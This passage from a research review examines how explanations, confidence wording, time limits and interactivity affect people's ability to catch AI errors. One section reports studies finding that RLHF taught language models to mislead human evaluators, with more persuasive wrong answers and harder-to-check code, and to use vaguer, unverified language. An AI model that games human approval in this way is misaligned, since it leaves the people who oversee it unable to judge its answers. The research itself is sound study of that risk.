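However, these percentages seem to include the intact reasoning, in which a reported error is a false alarm. They average about 46%, close to the average for all the reasoning in the experiment, whereas the average for flawed reasoning alone was about 58%. Confident wording clearly made people less inclined to report an error. It may also have made them worse at telling flawed reasoning from intact reasoning, but we cannot tell from the overall percentages.

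In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, explanations written in an extremely persuasive style were no more effective than neutral ones. Moderate signs of confidence and effort may be more convincing than obvious attempts to persuade.

### Wording matched to the model's confidence

If people respond to expressions of doubt, a model could use them only when its internal confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues used data from their second experiment to estimate how well this would work. They set two cut-offs for the model's internal confidence and assigned "not sure" to answers below the lower one, "somewhat sure" to those between the two, and "sure" to those above the higher one. They then kept only the trials in which the participant had happened to see the matching wording.

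In the trials that remained, people's confidence was better calibrated and had a higher AUC than with the models' ordinary explanations. This held for all three models, although the evidence for a higher AUC was weaker for PaLM 2. The result is encouraging, but it is a simulation, because nobody in the experiment used a system whose wording consistently matched its confidence. The selection also discarded about two thirds of the trials. The researchers chose the cut-offs to suit the data, which can exaggerate a benefit, though they report that the results were not very sensitive to the choice.

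A real system could do better or worse. People who used it for a while might learn to take "not sure" seriously, or they might stop noticing the phrase after seeing it so often.

The improvement also came from conveying the model's internal confidence, not from the reasons it gave. Showing that confidence as a percentage might have worked as well, but the experiment did not include a group that saw one. The benefit of matching the wording to the model's confidence depends on how reliable that confidence is, since a wrong answer with high confidence would still be worded as certain.

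Asking a model to sound unsure can make its explanation worse. One exam question asked what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity. But when the researchers told it to express doubt, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together. Adding a plain statement of confidence to an explanation would avoid this problem.

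Matched wording did not improve participants' own answers to the exam questions. Participants could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know what to replace it with. Someone who can look the answer up or ask an expert would benefit more from knowing that it is doubtful.

### Missing steps

Readers can see a false statement in an explanation, but they have to infer that a step is missing. Park and colleagues compared these two kinds of error. They took reasoning written by GPT-4V, an older model that can process pictures, and checked it for errors. They then removed an important step, added a contradiction or added an invented detail. Participants answered yes or no when asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

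| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Average agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Step missing | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction added | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail added | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People reported problems in reasoning with missing steps 24 percentage points more often than in intact reasoning. For contradictions and invented details, the difference was more than 50 points.

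People who missed an error rated the verdict and the system almost as highly as people who had read intact reasoning. Those who reported an error gave an average trust rating of 1.99, compared with 3.12 for those who did not. Missing the error may have led people to trust the model, or people who already agreed with the verdict may have read less critically. The experiment did not separate these two possibilities.

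The wording of the question probably made missing steps look harder to find than they are. A participant could notice a gap and still reasonably say that the reasoning contained no factual or logical error. Others may have thought the missing step too obvious to state, a possibility that Park and colleagues raise.

Their tests of AI models on the same task suggest that the choice of question matters. Models found 31% of the missing steps when told only to look for errors, and 79% when the prompt described the types of error, with no more false alarms. The researchers did not try the more specific question on people. Doing so would be cheap and would show whether readers need a better explanation or only a better idea of what to look for.

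Missing steps were also the most common error in unaltered reasoning from six models. Another model, GPT-5.2, did most of the classifying, but two people who checked a sample agreed 92% of the time. People may therefore be worst at noticing the kind of error they are most likely to encounter.

These results are about flawed reasoning rather than wrong answers. Moral questions often have no answer that participants could check, and reasoning with a missing step can still reach a sensible verdict. The results are most relevant where people have to approve the reasoning itself.

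### Doubts that a fixed text leaves open

A reader who suspects a mistake in a static explanation cannot ask about it and has to settle the doubt with prior knowledge or something else in the text. In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, people who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. For instance, GPT-3.5 judged false the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then stated that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. One participant wrote that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim. If the explanation had made the same error without contradicting itself, a reader who knew nothing about Hughes would have had little basis for rejecting it.

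In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, half of the participants saw two further assessments of each price by GPT-5.1, one based only on the photos and one based only on the specifications. The researchers expected people to take disagreement between the two as a warning, but seeing it had almost no effect. When the assessments disagreed and the overall advice was wrong, people overruled the advice 46.7% of the time if they could see the disagreement and 46.2% if they could not.

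The explanations offered little help with the conflict. One described the car's visible condition in the photos and the other described its specifications, but neither explained why the assessments differed or which deserved more weight. Participants also had no way of knowing that the advice was just as reliable when the assessments disagreed as when they agreed. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time either way, so ignoring the disagreement was reasonable.

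People did respond when the two assessments agreed. Seeing the agreement raised the share of right advice they followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, and lowered the share of wrong advice they overruled from 37.5% to 25.0%. Both assessments came from the same model, so they could easily share a mistake, but people seem to have treated them as independent opinions. The figures for wrong advice come from only eight cars of each kind, so their exact size is uncertain.

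More detail about the model can also distract people from the problem itself. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who could see how a model reached its prediction were sometimes less likely to notice a large error.

Giving people the evidence is one way to settle their doubts without a conversation. Si and colleagues showed one group the ten most relevant Wikipedia passages instead of an explanation. On claims that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, this group was right 54% of the time, compared with 35% for the group with explanations, but took much longer. Another group saw both and was right 43% of the time, so adding the explanation may have drawn people towards the wrong verdict even when they had the evidence. With 16 people in each group, this last comparison is only suggestive.

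None of these experiments tested whether people would have judged better if they could have asked questions. Their results are consistent with the idea that a fixed explanation leaves useful doubts unresolved, but people might ask the wrong questions if allowed to, or receive another persuasive answer.

### Explanations that helped people find errors

Some static explanations seem to help, and a plain reasoning trace may be one of them. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six ways of presenting GPT-5's reasoning about arithmetic, logic and factual questions. The 50 participants came from classes at the researchers' university. To test whether people could find mistakes, the researchers put one error into some of the traces and left the others correct.

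| Format | Chosen as the best overall | Correct traces flagged as wrong | Errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Reasoning chosen by majority vote among several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

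With plain step-by-step reasoning, people located nearly all the errors and raised the fewest false alarms. They also rated this format the easiest to understand and the one they would rely on most. The plan format was the most popular, but people located far fewer errors with it.

Lim and colleagues take this as evidence that people prefer formats that help them less. The preference is weak, at 13 of 50 people (26%) against 11 (22%). There were also few false alarms. Each person judged each format once in this task, and only some of the traces were correct, so the difference between 7.7% and 20.8% is probably about three people. The paper's main results include no significance tests for these comparisons. The gap in locating errors, 95.5% against 57.1%, is large enough to take more seriously.

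Even so, the format may not be the only cause. Participants saw the same problem in all six formats, so they could compare a flawed trace with a correct one, which ordinary users could not do. For the factual questions, the researchers put errors into only two of the formats, so the formats were not tested on the same mix of problems. The researchers also designed the errors to be easy to locate. The result shows that people can find a clear mistake in a short, orderly trace, but it is weaker evidence about whether they can find the subtle mistakes that GPT-5 makes by itself.

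In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, reasoning traces made people more likely to accept the model's answers whether or not the answers were right. Only the pair of arguments, one for the answer and one against it, made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers can check the intermediate steps in a trace one at a time only if they know enough, and Palod and colleagues had deliberately recruited people who knew too little to solve the problems.

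Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, found that explanations increased people's reliance on right and wrong answers alike. However, people relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. The effect of inconsistency matches the way participants caught GPT-3.5's contradictions in the fact-checking experiment. Designers cannot count on this effect, since developers try to make models more consistent, and a consistent wrong explanation gives no such warning.

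The successful explanations all gave people material to check the answer against: the Wikipedia sentence in the experiment by González and colleagues, the sources and the short traces that Lim and colleagues used. A heatmap or a confident paragraph mostly shows people that the model had reasons. Fok and Weld (2024) similarly argue that explanations help when people can use them to verify an answer. The same type of explanation can therefore succeed on one task and fail on another. For example, a quoted sentence can establish who played a part in a television series, but a written reason for a car's price cannot establish the right price.

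This account is weaker because it came after most of the results. It would be more convincing if researchers rated in advance how well each explanation lets people check the answer, then used those ratings to predict which explanations would help.

### What the meta-analyses found

In *A meta-analysis of the utility of explainable artificial intelligence in human-AI decision-making*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) combined the results of many experiments to estimate average effects. They found that people did better with an AI's help than alone, but that adding explanations to the AI's predictions brought no further improvement. Marusich and colleagues note that their own result with written explanations is consistent with this, although the meta-analysis mainly covered explanations such as highlighted features and rules.

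*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and compared people working with an AI to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did worse, and whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference. In the newer used-car experiment, every group also scored below the AI's 75%.

The two analyses have similar results, but they do not show that explanations never work. An average effect near zero can come from many explanations that do nothing, or from some that help and others that harm. The table at the start of this section has examples of both within a few experiments. The analyses also combine different kinds of explanation and task, so they cannot be used to predict the effect of a particular design.

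Both meta-analyses rely mainly on people's overall performance, which depends on the share of wrong AI answers in each experiment. To find out whether explanations improve judgement, a future meta-analysis would need separate acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, which many experiments have not reported. Most of the experiments in both analyses also predate current language models, which write long, fluent explanations instead of the heatmaps and highlighted words that researchers tested before. The newer experiments give little reason to expect a better average result, but there are too few of them to replace the older estimates.

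## Time limits and the effort of checking

Many researchers limit how much time participants have to check an answer against its explanation, partly because participants could otherwise work out the answer themselves. Given an afternoon, they could read a long story and answer questions about it without help. With only a minute or two, they need the explanation, much as they would on a problem beyond their ability. Results from these experiments apply to people who lack knowledge only if lacking time has similar effects, which is doubtful. A hurried reader can still look up any one claim in the story, but someone who knows no chemistry may be unable to check a claim about chemistry even in an hour.

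Other researchers want to imitate real time pressure, such as that in an emergency room. For example, *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025) gave people either 15 seconds or 4 seconds per decision, with and without AI advice. An experiment that studies time pressure needs a comparison condition with less pressure, and its results apply only to pressure roughly similar to what participants felt.

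Time limits also control cost. Reading a 5,000-word story takes about 20 minutes. At $12 an hour, 1,000 judgements cost $4,000 if participants read the whole story each time, but $300 if they have 90 seconds. A researcher who sets a limit to save money should check that a longer limit gives the same result, because the result may otherwise be due to the short limit.

### Ninety seconds with a long story

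In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested whether written arguments help people who have not read the text. They recruited 194 people on Mechanical Turk to answer two-option questions, mostly about science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Participants could study each question for as long as they liked. They then had 90 seconds with the story and, if time ran out, another 30 seconds to choose an answer.

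Fourteen freelance writers, who had the full stories, wrote the explanations. For each option, a writer gave an argument of up to 500 characters and one to three short supporting quotations. One question asked what showed that a space pilot was humble. The right answer was that he did not expect people at an exclusive bar to treat him as a celebrity. The wrong answer was his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch, and the writer arguing for it quoted a line saying that he would have preferred something more tangible.

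| What participants had | Correct answers | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Story only | 68.0% | 69 seconds |
| Story and quotations | 73.3% | 54 seconds |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 71.7% | 57 seconds |

The accuracy figures cover only the questions with a wrong option that had tempted both hurried readers and people who had read the whole story, which were about half of the total. The conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions. Quotations made people faster and more accurate, and arguments added nothing.

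Palod and colleagues found that a pair of opposing arguments helped people judge exam answers, compared with seeing the answer alone. Parrish and colleagues used a stricter comparison, testing whether the arguments helped more than the quotations they cited would on their own.

Accuracy hardly changed when people had more time to read the arguments. The researchers tried limits of 90 and 120 seconds because several people in the pilot studies complained that they could not get through the arguments in 60 seconds. That limit may have been too short, since two full-length arguments with the average number of quotations come to about 2,200 characters, or some 370 words, which take about 90 seconds to read. In the main experiment, most people answered before their time was up, and those who took longer on average were no more accurate.

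This is good evidence that another half-minute would not have made the arguments useful, but the time limit could still be the reason they did not help. Even 120 seconds is a tenth of the time needed to read the story. Participants also earned a fixed amount per question, plus a bonus if they were right, so they had a reason to move on quickly under any of these limits. Parrish and colleagues suggest that people may have rushed when given 120 seconds just as they did when given 60. Limits of 5 and 20 minutes would be a better test. With 20 minutes, the quotations might stop helping too, since people could find the important lines themselves.

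More time might not fix the arguments' other weaknesses. Half of them defended a wrong answer, and neither writer responded to the other. Parrish and colleagues think a longer debate might correct this. Of 91 participants who answered a follow-up survey, 21 had ignored the arguments from the start or stopped using them because they found them too misleading.

### Three minutes with a more persuasive model

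*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used questions from the same collection of long texts to study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method. In RLHF, developers reward a model for responses that people approve of, usually with an automatic score that imitates human ratings. A model could earn more reward by being right more often or by being more convincing when it is wrong.

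The researchers gave 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, three minutes to judge each answer or argument from a model. They gave ten students with programming experience ten minutes to judge each program written by another model. Neither sense of "non-expert" applies to the programmers, though they still had trouble finding the errors. The table compares judgements of the models before and after RLHF.

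| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved | Judgements that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Texts, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Texts, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

People approved more answers after the models were trained, although the models were hardly more accurate. The time limit was the same before and after training, so it can't explain the increase by itself, but it may have made the increase larger. People judging the texts used all three minutes, unlike most participants in the experiment by Parrish and colleagues, so they might well have caught more errors with more time. Someone who had read the whole text could notice that a statistic cited in a convincing argument wasn't in the text.

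Training also made the outputs harder to check. Faulty programs became more complex and had fewer helper functions (separate, named pieces of code that a reader can check one at a time). The students relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, their outputs misled people far less often, so the problem seems to come from the flawed reward rather than the training technique itself.

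The models had 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024. The increase in mistakes on programs was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). The researchers also began with a different selection of questions and later reweighted the results. Nobody judged the answers without the arguments, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without them.

A later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), supports the concern about training. It found that RLHF raised the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%, while vague wording, unverified claims and two other forms of misleading language became more common. The paper measured ratings and wording, not whether people with limited time accept wrong answers, so it is not a replication.

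### Time to look and time to decide

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) compared people with and without time pressure. Participants chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to the aliens' symptoms. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Its explanation named a symptom that participants could check against the rules. To create time pressure, the experiment showed half of the participants a 60-second countdown for each alien. The clock turned red at zero, but they could still continue.

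In a first experiment, 159 people alternated between working with and without the clock. After working with it, they stayed fast without it, which made the two conditions harder to compare. The second experiment therefore assigned each of 316 people to one condition for the whole session. The table shows its main results, listing the figures without the clock first. Accuracy includes half marks for the second-best medicine, and overreliance means following a recommendation that was wrong or second-best.

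| When the AI's advice appeared | Accuracy | Overreliance | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 66% → 51% | – | 86 → 44 seconds |
| At the start | 77% → 74% | 41% → 59% | 76 → 41 seconds |
| After a first answer | 79% → 76% | 36% → 44% | 79 → 55 seconds |

Time pressure significantly increased overreliance when the advice appeared at the start. Accuracy in that condition fell by only 3 points, partly because most of the advice was good and the second-best medicine still earned half marks. People without the AI lost 15 points, so the advice helped more under time pressure, even though people used it less critically. Everyone who got advice also got an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether time pressure makes explanations more or less useful.

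In Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, participants always gave a first answer before they saw the AI's suggestion. The researchers separately varied how long participants had to look at the case and how long they had to make a final decision after the suggestion. The effect of shortening the time to look at the case depended on the task. Shortening the time for the final decision usually made people follow the AI less, and they generally kept their first answer.

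Both results are consistent with hurried people keeping the first answer they have, which is the AI's if its advice comes first and their own if they have already decided. The 8-point rise in overreliance in the bottom row of the table does not fit this account well, but the rise was marginal and the time limit applied to both periods at once. Researchers should therefore report when a time limit applies as well as how long it is.

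Specialists may also rely more on AI under time pressure. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), participants assessed tissue samples with an AI's help. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (fully adopting it), their average reliance was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. Their confidence barely changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 out of 5, so it didn't reflect their increased reliance on the AI. Each average comes from 280 assessments, and the difference in reliance is small.

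### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. Suppose a right answer is worth 10 cents to someone, and the AI is right 80% of the time. Checking every answer gains them at most 2 cents per question on average, compared with always accepting the AI's answer. If they value their time at $12 an hour, 2 cents is worth six seconds, so an explanation is worth using only if it lets them check in less time than that.

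The researchers tested this idea in five studies with 731 people on Prolific. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time in most of the studies. The explanation was a highlighted path to the AI's chosen exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so people could check the answer by following the path.

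In the first study, with 340 people, highlighted paths reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 by 50 squares), where following a line is much less work than searching for the exit. The researchers had also predicted a reduction in medium mazes (25 by 25) but did not find one. The paths did not reduce overreliance in small mazes (10 by 10), which people could easily solve themselves.

The second study replaced the line with written directions, such as "left, up, right", which described the same path but were tedious to follow. Overreliance was higher than with the line in both medium and large mazes, and about the same as with no explanation. A third, exploratory study made errors more obvious by colouring the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

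In the last two studies, larger bonuses reduced overreliance, and participants gave up more of their pay for explanations that saved more effort. When they could choose to work with or without the explanation, they gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

The maze studies are strong evidence that the effort of checking matters, because the researchers varied it directly. But they are a best case for explanations, because every wrong path visibly broke the rules of the maze, whereas a wrong answer from a language model can come with an argument that has no visible flaw. Vasconcelos and colleagues also use their account to explain why earlier experiments found no benefit. For example, they suggest that in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, the reviews were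 too easy to need an explanation and the arguments about law school questions were too hard to follow. This is plausible, but without separate measurements of effort, the account could explain almost any result after the fact.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation's value depends on whether it lets people verify the answer, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification with any kind of explanation. An unbroken path through a maze proves that an exit is right, but a heatmap on a bird's throat does not prove that the bird is a wren, however easy the heatmap is to read. In such cases, making the explanation simpler won't help.

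The results of Parrish and colleagues fit both arguments. The quotations saved people time and linked to the relevant parts of the story, so people could read them in context. The arguments shown to participants added more reading and, without the quotations, gave them nothing to check. Even the quotations raised accuracy by only about 5 points, perhaps because a real quotation can still support a wrong answer.

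### Making people wait, decide first or ask

Designers can try to interrupt people who skip a check they could easily make. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such interruptions, called *cognitive forcing functions*. On Mechanical Turk, 199 participants saw photos of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient to remove 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds, give their own answer first, or click a button to see the suggestion. The table shows how well participants chose the ingredient to remove.

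| | No AI | AI shown immediately | Wait, decide first or ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The interruptions reduced overreliance, with no significant difference among the three versions, but people who had no AI did much better on the questions that the AI got wrong. The interruptions did not improve overall accuracy. Given that a quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, the figures imply that when a suggestion was correct, people were right about 72% of the time if it appeared immediately and 67% of the time with an interruption. The interruptions seem to have helped people avoid some of the AI's errors but also made them miss some of its correct suggestions.

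These results fit the cost-benefit account. Accepting the AI's answer saves less time if people have to wait for it, and people who have already given their own answer have done most of the work of checking. Buçinca and colleagues instead attribute the results to people relying on quick habits until something makes them think. Both explanations predict less overreliance, so this experiment cannot distinguish between them. The effect of bonuses in the maze studies favours the cost-benefit account, although money could also prompt people to break a habit.

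The experiment also shows that people do not always check an answer when they can. The AI's mistakes came from missing the main source of carbohydrates on the plate, and the explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so people could have compared the list with the photo. Most accepted the wrong suggestion when it appeared immediately. This is compatible with Fok and Weld's argument, which is that checking is necessary for an explanation to help, not that people will always check.

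We don't know whether the interruptions made people read the explanations more carefully. No group saw the AI's suggestions without explanations, and people may instead have formed their own opinion while they waited. The benefit also may not carry over to every task. In the alien experiment, Swaroop and colleagues found that asking people for an answer first significantly reduced overreliance only under time pressure. They suggest that unfamiliar logic puzzles already make people think carefully, so an interruption helps less.

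Interruptions may also give more help to people who enjoy difficult thinking, as measured by a short questionnaire. On questions where the AI was wrong, these people chose both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement 2% of the time without an interruption and 11% of the time with one. For the others, the increase from 3% to 6% was not significant. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to remove, so the evidence for unequal benefits is mixed.

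### More effort without better judgement

Johnson tried to make people more careful by raising the stakes. In the higher-stakes group, the invented bone disease was life-threatening, and participants believed they could lose a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%. In the lower-stakes group, the disease was mild, the bonus was £1.50 and the threshold was 75%. When they had the AI's advice, the 28 people in the higher-stakes group took longer than the 24 in the lower-stakes group but accepted more wrong advice.

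A closer analysis covered cases in which someone's first diagnosis was right and the AI's was wrong. At low stakes, people who took longer were more likely to keep their right answer, and an increase of one standard deviation in decision time roughly tripled the odds. At high stakes, the estimated connection between time and keeping the right answer was close to zero. This suggests that the benefit of taking longer disappeared rather than reversed, although Johnson describes people as deferring more to wrong advice the longer they took.

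Higher bonuses reduced overreliance in the mazes, where people who keep searching will eventually find the exit. In Johnson's experiment, the AI gave no explanations, and looking longer at an ambiguous image may not have shown whether its advice was right. Johnson suggests that the difficult task made people doubt their own judgement and defer to the AI. If so, encouraging people to try harder will work only when more effort can improve their answers. Because the experiment had only 52 participants, this is a hypothesis to test in a larger experiment that varies both the stakes and the explanation.

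### Recording and reading response times

Researchers should record when the question, advice and explanation each appear, and when the participant gives a first and a final answer. A single total would not separate time to look from time to decide, a distinction that Cao and colleagues studied. The total also depends on when timing starts. The 54 to 69 seconds in the story experiment exclude the time people spent reading the question. In a design that makes people wait 30 seconds, the total includes time when they had no explanation to read.

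A long response time may mean that a participant was thinking hard or had taken a break. Breaks affect medians less than averages, and recording when participants switch to another window can help identify breaks. Swaroop and colleagues excluded people who took much longer on one question than on the rest, as well as those who spent less than three seconds on at least three questions. The second rule, like other minimum times, could remove people who simply accepted the AI's advice.

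People can work quickly without being careless. Those with quotations answered questions about the stories 15 seconds faster than those without them and were more accurate. Time limits can also hide differences in effort. Wen and colleagues checked whether people had become lazier when judging the trained model, but those judging texts used the full three minutes for both models, so comparing their times could not show much about effort. The programmers' records were more informative and showed that they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Records of people's actions, such as running a test or opening a quotation in context, are better evidence of checking than time alone.

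Comparing fast and slow responses can also be misleading. Suppose people take 20 seconds on easy questions and get 90% right, but take 60 seconds on hard ones and get 60% right. Slower responses will be less accurate on average, even if extra time helps on every question. Comparing people has a similar problem, because slow readers and careful thinkers both take longer. Johnson's analysis reduced these problems by allowing for differences between people and between images, but it could not show that taking longer caused better decisions. Researchers need to assign time limits at random to test that.

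Swaroop and colleagues report that people who overrelied more responded faster, with a correlation of −0.04 under time pressure and a p-value of 0.0008. In a sample of about 138 people, a correlation that small would have a p-value of about 0.6, so at least one of the printed figures must be wrong or mislabelled. A plot of each person's response time against their overreliance would show how strong the relationship is.

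## Explanations that participants can question

An interactive explanation lets people follow up on a doubt, for example by asking why a heatmap ignores a bird's tail. Researchers have tested four main kinds of interaction, and each changes something besides the information people get.

| Interaction | What it can add to a fixed text | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the input | The model's output for cases the participant chooses | People spend longer, and look mostly at the features they decide to change |
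| Asking a chatbot | Answers to the participant's own questions | Fluent replies can persuade people even when they are false |
| Asking a human expert | Answers that take account of what confused the participant | The expert may encourage people or hint at the right response |
| Hearing two sides answer each other | Objections from someone with a reason to look for flaws | There is more to read, and the better arguer may win |

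A gain could come from something in the last column instead of the explanation. People who chat about heatmaps for fifteen minutes may do better afterwards because they spent that time looking at heatmaps. A chat may also help just by slowing people down, like the interruptions that make people wait or decide first.

The first three kinds mostly tell people about the model and how to read its explanations. This information helps people judge an answer only if they can use it to work out where the model will fail. In a debate, the speakers argue directly about which answer is right.

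### Changing the input and watching the output

In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) let lay people experiment with a model. They recruited 1,296 people on Mechanical Turk for each of three tasks. In the first, participants predicted whether a criminal defendant would break the terms of pretrial release. In the second, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third, they read a short biography and chose the person's profession from five options.

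The static explanation highlighted in colour the facts or words that counted for and against the model's prediction. The interactive version also let participants change details such as a defendant's age and past arrests, or delete words from a biography, to see whether the prediction changed. Participants practised on five or six examples and then judged 20 new cases.

Interactive explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, and they did not reduce overreliance. On the task about release before trial, people who had interactive explanations throughout accepted more wrong predictions than any other group, though not significantly more than people with static explanations. Yet on both tasks about defendants, people were significantly more likely to call the model's help useful when the explanations were interactive.

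With 216 people in each condition, the experiment would probably have detected even a fairly small benefit. The comparison also favoured the interactive version. People in the interactive conditions took about 12 minutes, compared with 7 in the others, and they saw the numerical weight of each feature, while the static groups saw only colours. The interactive groups did no better despite these advantages, which makes the lack of benefit more convincing.

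One likely reason is that the models were simple. Each feature added or subtracted a fixed amount, so people could learn what a feature did from a few tries. In a pilot study with 15 people, one participant used the controls on the first few examples and then felt no need for them, while others hardly used them. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Liu and colleagues responded by adding a demonstration video and a counter that reminded people to use the controls.

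A more basic reason is that the controls show what the model would predict for a different defendant, not what that defendant would do. Some of the model's patterns also contradicted people's intuitions. For example, it treated a violent offence as a sign that someone would comply with the terms of release, while a pilot participant thought it should be the opposite. Changing the offence and seeing how the prediction changed would not show whether the model or the participant was right. *Liu and colleagues* cite an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which interactive explanations improved people's understanding of a model, but understanding a model is different from judging its answers.

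The controls may also have affected which facts people considered. In a survey afterwards, people who had used interactive explanations were more likely to name age and type of offence as important to their decisions on one task, and race and sex on the other. The researchers worry that the controls reinforced existing biases, since people could go straight to the features they already suspected. This analysis was exploratory. Race was also among the three features most strongly related to reoffending in that data, so people may partly have been responding to a real pattern.

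### Asking an expert

Changing the input is of little use to someone who does not know what the colours on a heatmap mean. A conversation can provide that kind of missing knowledge. Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) tested this in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* with 120 people recruited through an online forum and emails to university students and staff. None had been involved in research on explainable AI.

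Participants saw five photos for which three image classifiers gave the same labels but different explanations. They had to pick the classifier that would be most accurate on new photos. The researchers chose photos for which the better classifiers had more sensible explanations. In a photo of a Siamese cat, for instance, the best classifier used both the head and the body and ignored the background.

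Half of the participants then discussed an example with what they believed was a chatbot, but a human expert typed the replies. The other half spent 15 minutes, the average length of a conversation, with the written explanation. Everyone then retook the same test. The table shows how often they picked the best classifier, where guessing would be right a third of the time. For photos, LIME marks the regions that contributed most to the answer.

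| Explanation | Conversation with an expert | Reading alone |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 38% → 53% | 37% → 40% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 82% → 92% | 81% → 79% |

The conversation group improved significantly more than the reading group. Both groups had about the same time, so extra time cannot explain the difference. However, people waiting for a timer may not have been studying. The reading group's rating of LIME's usefulness fell from 5.67 to 5.33 out of 7, which could be a sign of boredom or frustration.

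However, the groups did not have the same information. Participants in the conversations asked 397 questions, many about the basics of machine learning and how the explanation methods worked. A longer written introduction could have answered many of these. An expert could also tell participants what distinguishes a good heatmap from a bad one, which is nearly the same as telling them how to pass the test. The experiment shows that a conversation with an expert helped more than that particular page, but not that people learn more by asking questions than by reading.

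It also did not test whether people could catch errors. The three classifiers gave identical answers, so participants compared models and never had to accept or reject an answer.

### Asking a chatbot

Human experts are too expensive for everyday use, so *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with real chatbots. Twenty people talked to LLaVA-1.5, an older language model that can process pictures. Another 20 talked to a version that the researchers had trained further on artificial conversations about explanations, after filtering out replies that looked false. A third group of 20 read the written explanation for 15 minutes.

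Averaged over the four explanation methods tested, the share of correct choices rose from 45% to 47% in the reading group, from 46% to 54% with the original chatbot, and from 46% to 67% with the retrained one. The groups differed significantly in how much they improved. Each person answered only five questions, so the largest gain is about one more correct choice per person. Only five people used each combination of chatbot and explanation method, too few to show which method benefits most from a conversation.

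Both chatbot groups could ask whatever they liked, but the group with the more accurate, retrained chatbot gained more. This suggests that the benefit came at least partly from the content of the replies, not just from chatting. Three people rated a sample of 30 replies from each chatbot and judged about 72% of the original's replies factually correct, compared with 83% of the retrained version's. Even the retrained chatbot was wrong about one time in six. Its users had little way to notice the errors, and they also reported the largest increase in trust in the explanations.

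Greater trust in an AI has a drawback if it leads people to accept wrong answers. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a conversational assistant with a dashboard, a screen where people could look up several explanations. People who used the assistant understood the AI better and trusted it more. But people relied on the AI too much with either one, and more so when a language model ran the conversation. The researchers suspect an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people who have received an explanation think they understand the system better than they do. A chatbot that replies smoothly to every question could strengthen that illusion.

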